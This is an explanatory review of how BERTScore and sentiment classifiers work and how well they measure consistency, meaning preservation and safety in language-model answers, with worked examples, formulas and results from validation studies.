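# BERTScore and Sentiment Classifiers as Measures of Safety and Consistency in Language-Model Outputs

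## What the two scores are and what they are asked to show

BERTScore and sentiment classifiers both score text automatically. BERTScore rates how similar two texts are by matching each token (a word or a piece of a word) in one text to its closest token in the other. A sentiment classifier rates the tone of a single text as positive, neutral or negative. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) developed BERTScore to evaluate machine translations and image captions. Many sentiment classifiers were trained on film reviews, product reviews or tweets.

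Researchers now apply BERTScore and sentiment classifiers to the answers of language models, mostly because computing the scores takes few resources and no human reader. They often use the scores to support claims that go beyond what the scores measure, such as that a model gives the same advice every time, that a rewritten message keeps its meaning, or that a model's output is harmless. These claims can be wrong even when the scores are computed correctly.

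### Why free text needs a proxy

A program can mark a multiple-choice test by comparing letters with a key. Free text has no such key, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways and a wrong one may differ from it by a single word. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard test sets for language models) and found that 81.3% still used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, while 46.4% included free-response questions.

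Counting shared words is more forgiving than exact matching, but it can score a sentence with a different meaning above a paraphrase. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the reference sentence is "people like foreign cars". Two older word-matching metrics, BLEU and METEOR, score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

Human judgement remains the standard for checking other measures, but it is expensive and hard to scale, as Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*. Evaluators therefore measure a proxy in place of the quality they care about. For similarity scores, someone writes a good answer (the reference), a program compares the model's answer (the candidate) with it, and the evaluator assumes that closer means better. This assumption is reasonable for translation, where the reference and candidate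 both render the same sentence. It gets weaker as the number of good answers grows, and for a question such as how to spend a free afternoon, there may be no single reference that a good answer needs to resemble. In tests of consistency, both texts are model answers, so comparing them gives no information about quality.

Similarity scores like BERTScore compare texts by their embeddings rather than their spelling. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent a token or a whole text, and texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which equals 1 when they point the same way. BERTScore matches tokens between two texts and averages the cosine similarities of the matches. Oliva and colleagues warn that two sentences can still be rated as similar when a "not" in one of them gives them opposite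 meanings.

A sentiment classifier usually returns a class and a degree of confidence, which the evaluator converts to a number. (Some scorers, such as VADER, instead add up word ratings from a dictionary.) *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) describes a typical conversion, in which the score is minus the confidence if the class is negative, zero if it is neutral, and plus the confidence if it is positive. Of 12,933 answers scored this way, 11,879 got exactly zero. The answers concerned commercial brands, but the classifier was not given the brand each question was about. A negative score therefore meant only that the classifier had labeled the whole answer negative, and could not show that the answer was hostile or advised against the brand.

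Two other tools are used as alternatives to these scores or as checks on them. An entailment classifier takes two texts and estimates whether the second must be true if the first is. Unlike cosine similarity, entailment has a direction. "The shop opens every day" entails "the shop opens on Sundays", but not the reverse. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade another model's output. Its instructions are in ordinary language, so the same judge can grade meaning, tone or safety, though Oliva and colleagues note that its grades also change with the wording of the prompt.

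### Five properties that come apart

Suppose someone asks a model whether they can clean the bath with bleach mixed with vinegar. They should not, because the mixture releases chlorine gas. Here are four answers the model might give, compared by how a human reader would see their meaning and effect.

| | Answer | Wording close to A? | Same meaning as A? | Correct? | Tone | Safe to follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
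| A | "No. Bleach mixed with vinegar gives off chlorine, a poisonous gas." | – | – | yes | negative | yes |
| B | "Don't. You would be breathing toxic fumes straight away." | no | nearly | yes | negative | yes |
| C | "Yes. Bleach mixed with vinegar gives off chlorine, a harmless gas." | very | opposite | no | mildly positive | no |
| D | "Happy cleaning! Use the bleach alone, though, as vinegar turns it bright blue." | no | same advice, other reason | no | positive | yes |

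Similarity is a relation between two texts. C differs from A in two of eleven words, while B shares no words with A, so C is closer to A in wording. An ideal measure of similarity in *meaning* would rank B closer to A, and embeddings are an attempt at such a measure.

Consistency is the degree to which a model's answers to the same or equivalent prompts have the same meaning. A model that answered A and then B would be consistent, and one that answered A and then C would not. D is harder to classify because it gives the same advice as A but for a different, invented reason. Whether A and D count as consistent depends on whether the evaluator cares about what the user will do or what the user will believe.

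Correctness depends on how an answer relates to the world, so comparing a model's answers with one another cannot establish it. A model that gave answer C every time would be perfectly consistent, whether or not C was correct. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) reports a similar case, in which six models advised a household on whether to vote for cleaner rivers at a given yearly tax. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 first-round draws, even when the tax was $3,000 a year on an income of $75,000. Its votes were perfectly consistent but useless as advice, because the price made no difference to them.

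A text has a positive tone when it evaluates its subject favorably. The two correct answers in the table have the most negative tone because a warning has to mention the danger. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes the prompt for a GPT-4.1 sentiment judge, which defines "positive" to include text indicating that a situation, action or object is good, helpful or safe. By that definition, C is positive because it describes a poison as harmless. The definition is reasonable for sentiment, but the resulting score does not measure safety.

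Safety here concerns the harm an answer could do to the person who acts on it or to others. D is false, but following it would not cause anyone to inhale chlorine. Definitions vary more for safety than for the other four properties, and Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example of a concept with a contested definition. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) counts a response as safe if a judge model finds no breach of five policies, on hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit material and private data. The policy on dangerous content covers self-harm, violence, weapons and illegal substances. Read literally, it would probably allow C, because C is just a mistake about household chemistry.

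### Three tests of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where properties such as personality cannot be measured directly the way height can. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces its core to two requirements from the 1950s. Measurements of the same property should agree with each other (convergent validity), and a measurement should not track other properties (discriminant validity). Alexander and Kling add a practical version for questions without an answer key, which is that responses should change in the right direction with whatever ought to matter and should not change with anything else. They wrote this about models' answers, but it works just as well for the scores that evaluators give those answers. For BERTScore and sentiment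 classifiers, it leads to three tests.

A score can be validated by its agreement with human judgement. People rate a set of texts for some property, and the score should rank the texts in roughly the same way. Agreement supports the score only as a measure of the property they rated. Zhang and colleagues compared BERTScore with human ratings of translations and captions, so their results don't show whether it tracks, for example, the consistency of medical advice. Oliva and colleagues find that the developers of different metrics validated them on different tasks and datasets and with different statistics, so a good correlation in one setting does not carry over to another. Papers often don't state which quality a metric is supposed to measure, which leaves nothing definite to validate. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, had annotators read 50 papers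 on text generation, and only 21–36% of the mentions of a metric came with such a statement.

A score should not be sensitive to differences that are irrelevant to the property it measures. If that property is consistency of meaning, a change in wording, length or word order that preserves the meaning should not change the score. With A as the reference, B should score close to the maximum.

A score should be *sensitive to what matters*, falling sharply when a candidate swaps "poisonous" for "harmless", drops a "not" or multiplies a dose by ten. C should score far below B.

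Either of the last two tests is easy to pass alone. A score that never changes is perfectly insensitive to wording, and one that drops at every changed word will catch every reversal of meaning. So the score should drop more when the meaning changes than when only the wording does. A score can fail at this and still correlate well with human ratings on average. If most of the wrong answers in a collection also happen to be worded differently from the reference, the score will match human ratings nearly everywhere and still rank pairs like B and C in the wrong order.

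Passing all three would not prove that a score can be trusted. Alexander and Kling treat passing their own tests as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a model's judgement, and the same caution seems right for a score.

### Where the scores are in use in 2026

LLM judges have taken over much of this work. Yang and colleagues analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found that the share using LLM judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, overtaking human evaluation, which fell from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked their judge against people. About 95% of the papers still used automatic metrics, and BERTScore is one of the two that dominate research on summarization. Yang and colleagues recommend it over plain word matching because it measures similarity in meaning rather than exact vocabulary.

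BERTScore comes closest to measuring safety in work on detoxification, where a system automatically rewrites offensive messages as civil ones. The system has to remove the offence and keep the content. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) lists BERTScore as a popular choice for checking that the content is kept. In *Detoxifying Toxic Communication*, Arshadi Soufiani, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a detoxifier for workplace chat and tested it on tweets. They report a mean BERTScore of 0.930 between original and rewritten messages and conclude that the system "consistently retained the intended meaning". A separate classifier rated 1,469 of 2,062 rewritten messages (71.2%) as non-toxic.

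These two figures need to be read together, because a detoxifier that returned every insult unchanged would get a perfect BERTScore of 1. The classifier still labels 593 messages as toxic, so some of the high similarity may come from messages that the system barely changed, which the average does not separate from faithful rewrites.

*AEGIS* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where this seems to have happened. Two English detoxifiers, the older ParaDetox and one version of the paper's own system, tied with a BERTScore of 0.91. An LLM judge (Gemini 2.5 Pro, grading from 1 to 5) gave ParaDetox 5.00 for keeping the meaning and 1.53 for removing the toxicity, which suggests that it mostly left the text alone. The judge gave the AEGIS version 3.03 and 4.43. If the judge is even roughly right, two very different kinds of output received the same BERTScore. But the judge is itself a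 proxy, and Park and colleagues say that larger-scale human evaluation is still needed. In one of their Chinese examples, a sentence describing disabled people as a burden to society became one describing them as a part of society, which is a better thing to say but does not keep the original meaning.

BERTScore also appears under other names. *COMPASS* (Dessureault, Iliho Manzi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure "semantic coherence" in a framework that checks AI agents for ethics and legal compliance.

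Safety-related work uses sentiment scores in at least two ways. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) treats negative sentiment as the undesirable property. An off-the-shelf scorer rates ten generated stories per prompt, and the method then searches for the parts of the prompt responsible for the negative tone. Huang and colleagues report sentiment alongside safety in their study of how further training undoes a model's earlier training. They track a "Safety Rate" on malicious prompts and a "Positive Score" on film reviews. To compute the Positive Score, they give a model the first two to eight tokens of a review, let it continue, and count the share of continuations that a sentiment classifier labels positive. Both figures stand in for the "alignment score" in their theory, but they state that safety and sentiment are different criteria, each with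 its own set of aligned answers.

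## How BERTScore turns two texts into a number

Computing BERTScore requires two texts and an encoder, a neural network that returns an embedding for each token in a text. The score is named after one such encoder, BERT, which dates from 2018. Other encoders also work, and Zhang and colleagues recommend for English RoBERTa-large, a larger network of the same kind.

### Matching tokens

The program first cuts both texts into tokens, keeping common words whole and splitting rare ones into pieces. The encoder then passes each text's tokens through a stack of layers (24 in RoBERTa-large). Each layer updates every token's embedding with information from the other tokens. The resulting embeddings are called contextual because the same word gets a different embedding in different contexts, as "gas" does in "chlorine gas" and "step on the gas".

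Encoders learn to produce these embeddings mostly by predicting hidden words in ordinary text. Some rival metrics also learn from human ratings of translations. Zhang and colleagues avoided using ratings because they are costly to collect and because a metric fitted to one set of texts may do badly on others. But their choice means the encoder usually has no training in judging whether two texts agree.

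Next, the program computes the cosine similarity between every token of the reference and every token of the candidate. Suppose the reference is "gas is poisonous" and the candidate is "the fumes are toxic". The result is a 3-by-4 table, filled here with invented numbers that make the arithmetic easy:

| | the | fumes | are | toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gas | 0.50 | **0.80** | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| is | 0.65 | 0.40 | **0.90** | 0.45 |
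| poisonous | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.45 | **0.85** |

BERTScore averages the largest numbers in each row (in bold) to get the recall, here (0.80 + 0.90 + 0.85) / 3 = 0.85. It then does the same for the columns to get the precision, (0.65 + 0.80 + 0.90 + 0.85) / 4 = 0.80. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that falls closer to the smaller number. Here it is 2 × 0.80 × 0.85 / (0.80 + 0.85) ≈ 0.82.

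In general, suppose the reference has $m$ tokens with embeddings $r_1, \dots, r_m$, and the candidate has $n$ tokens with embeddings $c_1, \dots, c_n$. Then

$$R = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j} \cos(r_i, c_j) \qquad P = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{i} \cos(r_i, c_j) \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall falls when the candidate omits something in the reference, and precision falls when the candidate adds something. In the example, "the" has no good counterpart and lowers the precision. Swapping the two texts swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged, at least without the weighting described below. This is convenient for consistency tests, where there is no reason to choose one answer over the other as the reference.

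The matching is "greedy": each token is paired with the most similar token in the other text, even if that token is already paired with another. In the example, both "the" and "are" match with "is". MoverScore, a rival metric, instead looks for the best overall assignment between the two texts. The choice seems to make little difference. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (Chen, Belouadi and Eger, 2022) tests both metrics with the same 12-layer BERT on rated translations into English. The average correlation with the ratings was 0.354 for BERTScore and 0.350 for MoverScore.

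The formulas also ignore word order. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words, so if each word always had the same embedding, the pair would get a perfect score of 1. The score can fall below 1 only if the encoder gives words such as "Florida" different embeddings in the two sentences.

Users can optionally give rare tokens more weight, on the theory that "poisonous" tells a reader more than "is". The weight is the inverse document frequency (idf), computed from a collection of $M$ reference texts:

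$$\text{idf}(w) = -\log \frac{\text{number of references containing } w}{M}$$

Suppose "is" occurs in four of eight references, and "gas" and "poisonous" in one each. The weights are then log 2 for "is" and log 8 for the other two, a ratio of 1 to 3. The weighted recall is (3 × 0.80 + 1 × 0.90 + 3 × 0.85) / 7 ≈ 0.84, slightly lower than before because the easy match between "is" and "are" now counts for less. (The real program also adds a small correction for tokens that occur in none of the references.)

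### Why scores bunch near the top, and what rescaling does

BERTScore can range from -1 to 1, like cosine similarity, but scores from RoBERTa-large often lie between 0.85 and 0.95, according to *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note by three of BERTScore's developers.

The main cause is that contextual embeddings all point in roughly the same direction. If they were spread evenly, two random words would have an average cosine similarity of 0. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) reports that in almost all layers of BERT and two other models, the embeddings of all words occupy a narrow cone. In the last layer of GPT-2, two random words have an average similarity of nearly 1.

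Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the cone to a few of the numbers in each embedding. Across 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, the average similarity in the last layer of a 12-layer RoBERTa was 0.745, and two of the 768 numbers in each embedding contributed over 90% of it. Similarly, if a survey compared people by their height in millimetres and their answers on a scale from 1 to 5, the heights would swamp the answers and everyone would look alike.

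BERTScore raises the figure further because it averages only each token's best match. Two unrelated English sentences usually both contain a full stop and words like "the", which probably match closely.

To make the scores easier to read, Zhang and colleagues introduced rescaling. They paired up random sentences from the web (a million pairs according to the paper, half a million according to the note) and took the average BERTScore of these pairs as a baseline $b$. The rescaled score is

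$$\frac{\text{score} - b}{1 - b}$$

so an average random pair gets 0 and identical texts get 1. With RoBERTa-large, $b$ is about 0.83. A raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.07 / 0.17 ≈ 0.41, and 0.95 becomes 0.12 / 0.17 ≈ 0.71. A pair that scores below the baseline gets a negative number. On one set of translations from German to English, rescaling lowered the average from 0.9311 to 0.5758.

Rescaling only makes scores easier to read. With $b$ = 0.83, it multiplies every difference between scores by about 5.9, including differences that are just noise. It doesn't change how pairs of texts rank or how strongly their scores correlate with human ratings. So if raw BERTScore ranks the dangerous answer C higher than the correct answer B in the bleach example, rescaled BERTScore will too.

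Rescaling leaves the dominant numbers in the embeddings in place, so a correction that can change the ranking has to come earlier in the computation. Timkey and van Schijndel standardized each number in the embeddings (subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation) before computing cosines, and the results then fit human judgements of word similarity better. It is less clear how much the dominant numbers distort BERTScore, since the problem is worst in the later layers and BERTScore usually takes its embeddings from somewhat earlier ones.

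Rescaled scores are still easy to misread. A score of 0.71 does not mean that two texts share 71% of their meaning, and a score of 0 represents two unrelated sentences. Two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they would normally score well above 0 even if they gave opposite advice.

Readers can make the opposite mistake with raw scores and be impressed by a number that is ordinary for the scale. Arshadi Soufiani and colleagues reported a mean BERTScore of 0.930 for their workplace detoxifier. If that is a raw score from RoBERTa-large, it rescales to about 0.59.

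### Settings that change the score

BERTScore is a family of metrics, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing which metric produced it. The choice of encoder matters most, and the official software supports about 130. Zhang and colleagues say on its download page that the best one is a version of DeBERTa, a newer encoder, but the default for English is still RoBERTa-large. Chinese, Turkish and scientific English have their own defaults, and most other languages share a multilingual BERT.

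The second choice is which layer supplies the embeddings. Zhang and colleagues tested every layer of each encoder on a set of human-rated translations and kept the one whose scores agreed best with the ratings. This was layer 17 of 24 for RoBERTa-large and layer 9 of 12 for the smaller BERT. Agreement dropped in the final layers.

Zhang and colleagues' published results for existing translation systems show how much these choices matter. One English-to-German system had a raw F1 of 0.867 with multilingual BERT, and one German-to-English system had 0.943 with RoBERTa-large. After rescaling with a separate baseline for each encoder, the scores were 0.656 and 0.664, so nearly all of the gap came from the encoders' different scales.

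Rescaled scores from different encoders are not necessarily comparable. Rescaling fixes the two ends of the scale, but encoders can still differ in how they space out the texts in between. Comparing two scores is safe only if both were computed with the same settings, and a threshold, such as treating 0.9 as "similar", is safe only with the settings it was chosen for.

Idf weighting adds a dependence on the reference collection, so the same two texts can get different scores in different studies. Zhang and colleagues warn that the weights become unreliable when the collection is small. Chen and colleagues found that BERTScore's correlation with human ratings depended little on which collection supplied the weights. It was much more sensitive to the removal of common words before scoring, which is not part of standard BERTScore and mostly made agreement worse. (Many lists of such words include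 "not".)

Even software versions and stray spaces can affect the result. With RoBERTa, repeated spaces become extra tokens, and a faster version of the program that splits text into tokens gives different scores from the slower one. The official software therefore prints a code that records the settings. For example, a code that begins with `roberta-large_L17_no-idf` records the use of RoBERTa-large, layer 17 and no idf weighting. The rest of the code gives two software versions and shows whether the scores are rescaled. Zhang and colleagues ask users to publish the code with their results.

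The practice seems to help. When Chen and colleagues repeated the original BERTScore evaluation on translations into English, every correlation was within about 0.003 of the published value. They had more trouble with MoverScore and another competing metric, whose developers had supplied no such code, and could not confirm that either was better than BERTScore.

### Texts that are too long for the encoder

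BERT and RoBERTa accept at most 512 tokens, two of which are special markers. That leaves 510 for the text, or roughly 350 to 400 English words. The official software cuts off any text beyond that limit. The TorchMetrics implementation, documented on its *BERT Score* page, also trims long texts, at a length the user can set.

Language models' answers are often longer than the 510 tokens the encoder can receive. If two answers share their first 510 tokens, in which they lay out the options, and then recommend opposite courses of action, their BERTScore is exactly 1 because the encoder never receives the recommendations.

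For long texts, Zhang and colleagues suggest the encoder XLNet, which accepts longer inputs. Using it probably reduces accuracy somewhat. In their tests on single sentences translated from seven languages, the large version of XLNet agreed with human raters less closely than RoBERTa-large did for every language.

Newer encoders have raised the limit. *HOLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark of logical reasoning, uses ModernBERT-base, which takes up to 8,192 tokens. It splits longer texts into overlapping windows, keeps one embedding for each token in an overlap, and then matches tokens across both full texts. This is better than scoring the windows separately and averaging, since a point made early in one answer may come late in the other. However, its use of embeddings from layer 22, the last in ModernBERT-base, is questionable because scores from the last layers of older encoders agreed less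 well with human ratings.

### One embedding per token or one per text

A simpler way to compare texts by their embeddings is to turn each text into a single embedding with a sentence encoder and take the cosine similarity of the two. Papers may call either this or BERTScore "semantic similarity", but the two are different measurements on different scales. *HOLogicBench* uses BERTScore and also a separate sentence encoder, for a metric that compares reasoning steps.

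With one embedding per text, the program has no table of matches, so it cannot separate what the candidate left out from what it added. Users cannot give rare words extra weight or look up which words lowered the score, whereas the BERTScore software can draw the table as a picture. But whole-text embeddings need less computation for large consistency tests. A hundred answers to one prompt form 4,950 pairs, and comparing each pair takes only one dot product, while BERTScore has to fill in a full table.

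BERTScore is slower than the word-matching metric BLEU but still fast by most standards. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues used a single consumer graphics card to score a test set of 2,998 sentences in 15.6 seconds, or 192.5 sentence pairs per second. BLEU took 5.4 seconds on the same set.

### The 2019 validation

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 363 systems, 351 for translation and 12 for image captioning. The translations came from WMT, a yearly competition in which people rate the systems' output. The researchers had already used 50 of the translation systems to choose the best layers, so those 50 were not an independent test. The main results come from 149 systems in the 2018 competition.

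The table shows the results for translation into English. "Systems" is the Pearson correlation between the systems' average metric scores and their average human ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear relation. "Sentences" is the Kendall correlation between the metric's ordering of individual translations and the raters' ordering, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. BERTScore here is the unweighted F1 from RoBERTa-large.

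| Translated from | Number of systems | BLEU, systems | BERTScore, systems | BLEU, sentences | BERTScore, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 5 | 0.970 | 0.990 | 0.233 | 0.404 |
| German | 16 | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.415 | 0.550 |
| Estonian | 14 | 0.986 | 0.990 | 0.285 | 0.397 |
| Finnish | 9 | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.154 | 0.296 |
| Russian | 8 | 0.979 | 0.990 | 0.228 | 0.353 |
| Turkish | 5 | 0.657 | 0.499 | 0.145 | 0.292 |
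| Chinese | 14 | 0.978 | 0.988 | 0.178 | 0.264 |

BERTScore beat BLEU in every comparison except the ranking of Turkish systems. The Turkish result also varied widely with the version of BERTScore used. Precision alone reached 0.791, but recall reached only 0.054. Idf weighting raised F1 from 0.499 to 0.826, while switching to a smaller RoBERTa model lowered it to 0.280.

This is not surprising with only five systems. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) points out that Pearson's correlation is unstable for small samples, especially when the systems are close in quality. Zhang and colleagues also built 10,000 artificial systems by picking each sentence at random from one of the real ones. On these, BERTScore's correlation for Turkish was higher than BLEU's (0.760 against 0.586), but idf weighting now lowered it to 0.453. None of these figures supports a strong conclusion about Turkish or idf weighting.

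The same caution applies to the correlations of 0.99. *Tangled up in BLEU* warns that one or two unusually bad systems can inflate a correlation, because any reasonable metric will rank them last. Telling good systems apart is harder. For Czech, BERTScore had a correlation of 0.978 with human ratings across the artificial systems, but when used to pick the best of 100 of them, it agreed with the human ranking only 17.5% of the time. BLEU agreed 13.4% of the time, and guessing would agree 1% of the time.

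The sentence-level results are much weaker, and they are more relevant for judging a single answer. Ignoring ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.264 means that BERTScore put about 63% of pairs in the same order as the raters, and 0.550 means about 78%, compared with 50% by chance. Averaging over thousands of sentences cancels most of these errors, so a metric can rank systems almost perfectly while often being wrong about individual sentences.

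For image captions, the choice between precision, recall and F1 strongly affected how well BERTScore matched human judgments. Each image had about five human captions, and BERTScore took the highest score against any of them. Recall had a correlation of 0.888 with the share of captions that people judged at least as good as a human one. F1, which Zhang and colleagues generally recommend, had a correlation of 0.322, compared with 0.606 for the older metric METEOR. Precision had a slightly negative correlation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people mainly want a caption to mention the main objects, which recall comes closer to measuring.

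They found a similar split in a smaller test on shortened texts. Recall correlated better than precision with ratings of meaning (0.64 against 0.36), and precision correlated better with ratings of grammar (0.47 against 0.29). So validating one of the three scores doesn't validate the others.

The last test used sentence pairs designed to fool a metric, such as the two flights between New York and Florida. Each metric's score was the probability that it rated a random pair of true paraphrases above a random pair of non-paraphrases, where 0.5 is chance. BERTScore got 0.761 on ordinary pairs of questions and 0.685 on the adversarial pairs. BLEU fell from 0.707 to 0.527, and the best of the other metrics got 0.650 on the adversarial pairs. BERTScore was the most robust metric tested, but on the adversarial pairs it still ranked a false paraphrase above a true one almost a third of the time.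 Zhang and colleagues also noticed that it has trouble detecting factual errors, such as a wrong weekday.

The 2019 study gives good evidence that BERTScore can rank translation systems when human reference translations are available, and that it usually ranks them better than BLEU. But most of the texts were single sentences, while language-model answers are often several paragraphs long, and Zhang and colleagues had no ratings of consistency or safety.

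## Whether similar answers are consistent answers

A common way to measure consistency is to collect several answers from a model, compare every pair and average the results. Researchers first used this method on one-word answers. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Elazar, Kassner and colleagues called a model consistent if its behavior stays the same when the input is reworded without changing its meaning. They assembled 328 fill-in-the-blank sentences covering 38 kinds of fact and checked whether models filled the blank with the same word in every wording of the same fact. All the models they tested did poorly.

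Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, extended the measure to free text. For $n$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$,

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} f(y_i, y_j)$$

where $f$ is any function that rates the agreement of two answers from 0 to 1. Elazar and colleagues' measure is the case where $f$ is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. In free text, that $f$ is far too strict. "I love cats" and "felines are my favorite" would count as total disagreement, to take an example from *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2023). An evaluator can use BERTScore as $f$ instead, or an entailment classifier, or an LLM judge.

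When $f$ is a yes-or-no verdict, the formula gives the share of *pairs* that agree, which is usually lower than people expect. If four of five answers agree, only six of the ten pairs agree, so the consistency is 0.6.

The result also depends on how the evaluator obtained the answers. In the 2023 study, the OpenAI model text-davinci-003 scored 53.9 out of 100 when the researchers reworded the question, but 82.1 when they kept the question fixed and varied only the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Rewording must also preserve the question's meaning. *The Simpsons* first aired as short cartoons in 1987 and as a half-hour show in 1989, so a model that gives different dates for the two is not being inconsistent.

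### From "similar" to "the same meaning"

The argument for using BERTScore as $f$ is roughly that consistent answers have the same meaning, and texts with the same meaning have similar embeddings, so the average similarity of a model's answers measures its consistency.

The premise about consistent answers is true by definition. The premise about embeddings is mostly true for short texts of similar length, but it is less reliable when one answer is much longer than the other, because the extra material has no counterpart in the shorter answer.

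But even if both premises were always true, they would imply only that consistent answers get high scores. An evaluator who reports a high average wants to claim the converse, that answers with high scores are consistent. For that, answers with different meanings would also have to get low scores, which is unlikely when they answer the same question and so share much of their vocabulary.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested whether similar answers are consistent. They took 1,000 correct answers and changed only the key fact in each, such as "Paris" to "Madrid". Each new answer contradicted the original, but a general-purpose sentence encoder gave the pairs an average cosine similarity of 0.91. BERTScore is a different measure, but it has the same weakness when a negation or number changes.

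Averaging then makes the contradictions hard to see. Suppose that pairs with the same meaning score 0.95 (an invented figure) and contradictory pairs score 0.91. Five answers that all agree average 0.95. If one of the five contradicts the rest, four of the ten pairs drop to 0.91 and the average falls to 0.934. Scoring each pair 1 for agreement and 0 for contradiction would lower the average from 1 to 0.6. The similarity average does fall, as it should, but a reader who saw only 0.934 would probably conclude the model was very consistent.

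### What people count as consistent

How bad this is in practice depends on how often real answers are similar but inconsistent, and measuring that requires human labels. Raj and colleagues collected some in 2022. They took questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception. They generated 8,956 rewordings, kept 3,962 after filtering, and gave them to four small OPT models. They also gave a sample of 100 questions to GPT-3. The models answered once with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and once with sampling, which picks at random among the probable ones.

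Three volunteers labeled 903 pairs of answers as consistent or inconsistent, and they agreed well (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). On answers from the largest OPT model, BERTScore matched the human labels clearly less well than the entailment classifier did, with a rank correlation of 0.54 compared with 0.70. The correlation was 0.52 for a classifier trained to detect paraphrases and 0.32 for counting shared words.

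The models are long out of date, but their scores are still useful for understanding the metrics. All scores below are out of 100, and a higher contradiction score means *less* consistency.

| Model and decoding | BERTScore | Paraphrase | Entailment | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M, greedy | 90.7 | 27.7 | 26.1 | 25.7 |
| OPT-2.7B, greedy | 90.3 | 37.6 | 27.4 | 28.6 |
| OPT-2.7B, sampled | 85.8 | 14.2 | 6.6 | 36.7 |
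| GPT-3, greedy | 92.3 | 62.2 | 42.5 | 11.3 |
| GPT-3, sampled | 90.8 | 54.0 | 32.0 | 14.1 |

Across ten combinations of model and decoding method, BERTScore ranged only from 85.6 to 92.3, while the paraphrase score ranged from 4.6 to 62.2. Raj and colleagues concluded that BERTScore is relatively uninformative as a measure of consistency. Its narrow range is weak evidence for that, since raw BERTScores always fall within a narrow range. If these scores were computed with RoBERTa-large, rescaling would widen their range to about 15 to 55.

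The order of the scores is a more serious problem, because rescaling can't change it. BERTScore rates sampled GPT-3 and greedy OPT-125M as equally consistent (90.8 and 90.7). By the paraphrase measure GPT-3 is about twice as consistent, and its contradiction score is little more than half as high. (The GPT-3 figures come from fewer questions, so the comparison is a bit rough.)

Raj and colleagues recommended entailment and paraphrase detection over BERTScore because two answers can be similar but inconsistent. The human labels support the recommendation for entailment but not for paraphrase detection, which matched the labels no better than BERTScore did.

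### A larger test with ordinary readers

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, ran a much bigger study, with 2,976 participants. They used 100 prompts, half of them questions about a short story from the CoQA dataset and half real messages to chatbots from the LMSYS-Chat-1M dataset. One of three small open models answered each prompt ten times. This gave 45 pairs of answers per prompt and 4,500 in total, of which 2,938 were unique. At least five people rated each unique pair from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (completely equivalent), and the researchers dropped the highest and lowest ratings before averaging.

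The table shows the rank correlation between each metric and the human ratings of pairs. The sentence encoder is Google's Universal Sentence Encoder.

| Model | Prompts | BERTScore | BLEU | Sentence encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | story questions | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| | chat messages | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | story questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| | chat messages | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
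| Mistral 7B | story questions | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| | chat messages | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| All | both | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Overall, BERTScore did slightly worse than BLEU, the older word-matching metric it had reliably beaten on translations. A likely reason is that all ten answers came from the same model. A human translator and a translation program may word the same content quite differently, but a model asked the same question twice tends to reuse its phrasing. Differences in wording are then more likely to reflect differences in content, so embeddings add less to what word matching already detects.

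Duplicate answers may also have raised all the figures. Only 756 of the 1,000 answers were unique, and every metric gives identical answers its maximum score. The correlations appear to cover all 4,500 pairs, though the study's description is not entirely clear.

All the metrics did worse on the chat messages, except BLEU on Mistral's answers. This matters more for safety work than the overall averages do, because the chat messages came from real users and are closer to what a deployed model receives. Wu and colleagues did not establish the cause, but they suggest that researchers have concentrated too much on artificial test sets. Length may also be a factor, since the answers to chat messages were two to three times as long (Mistral's averaged 134 tokens, against 49 for its answers to story questions).

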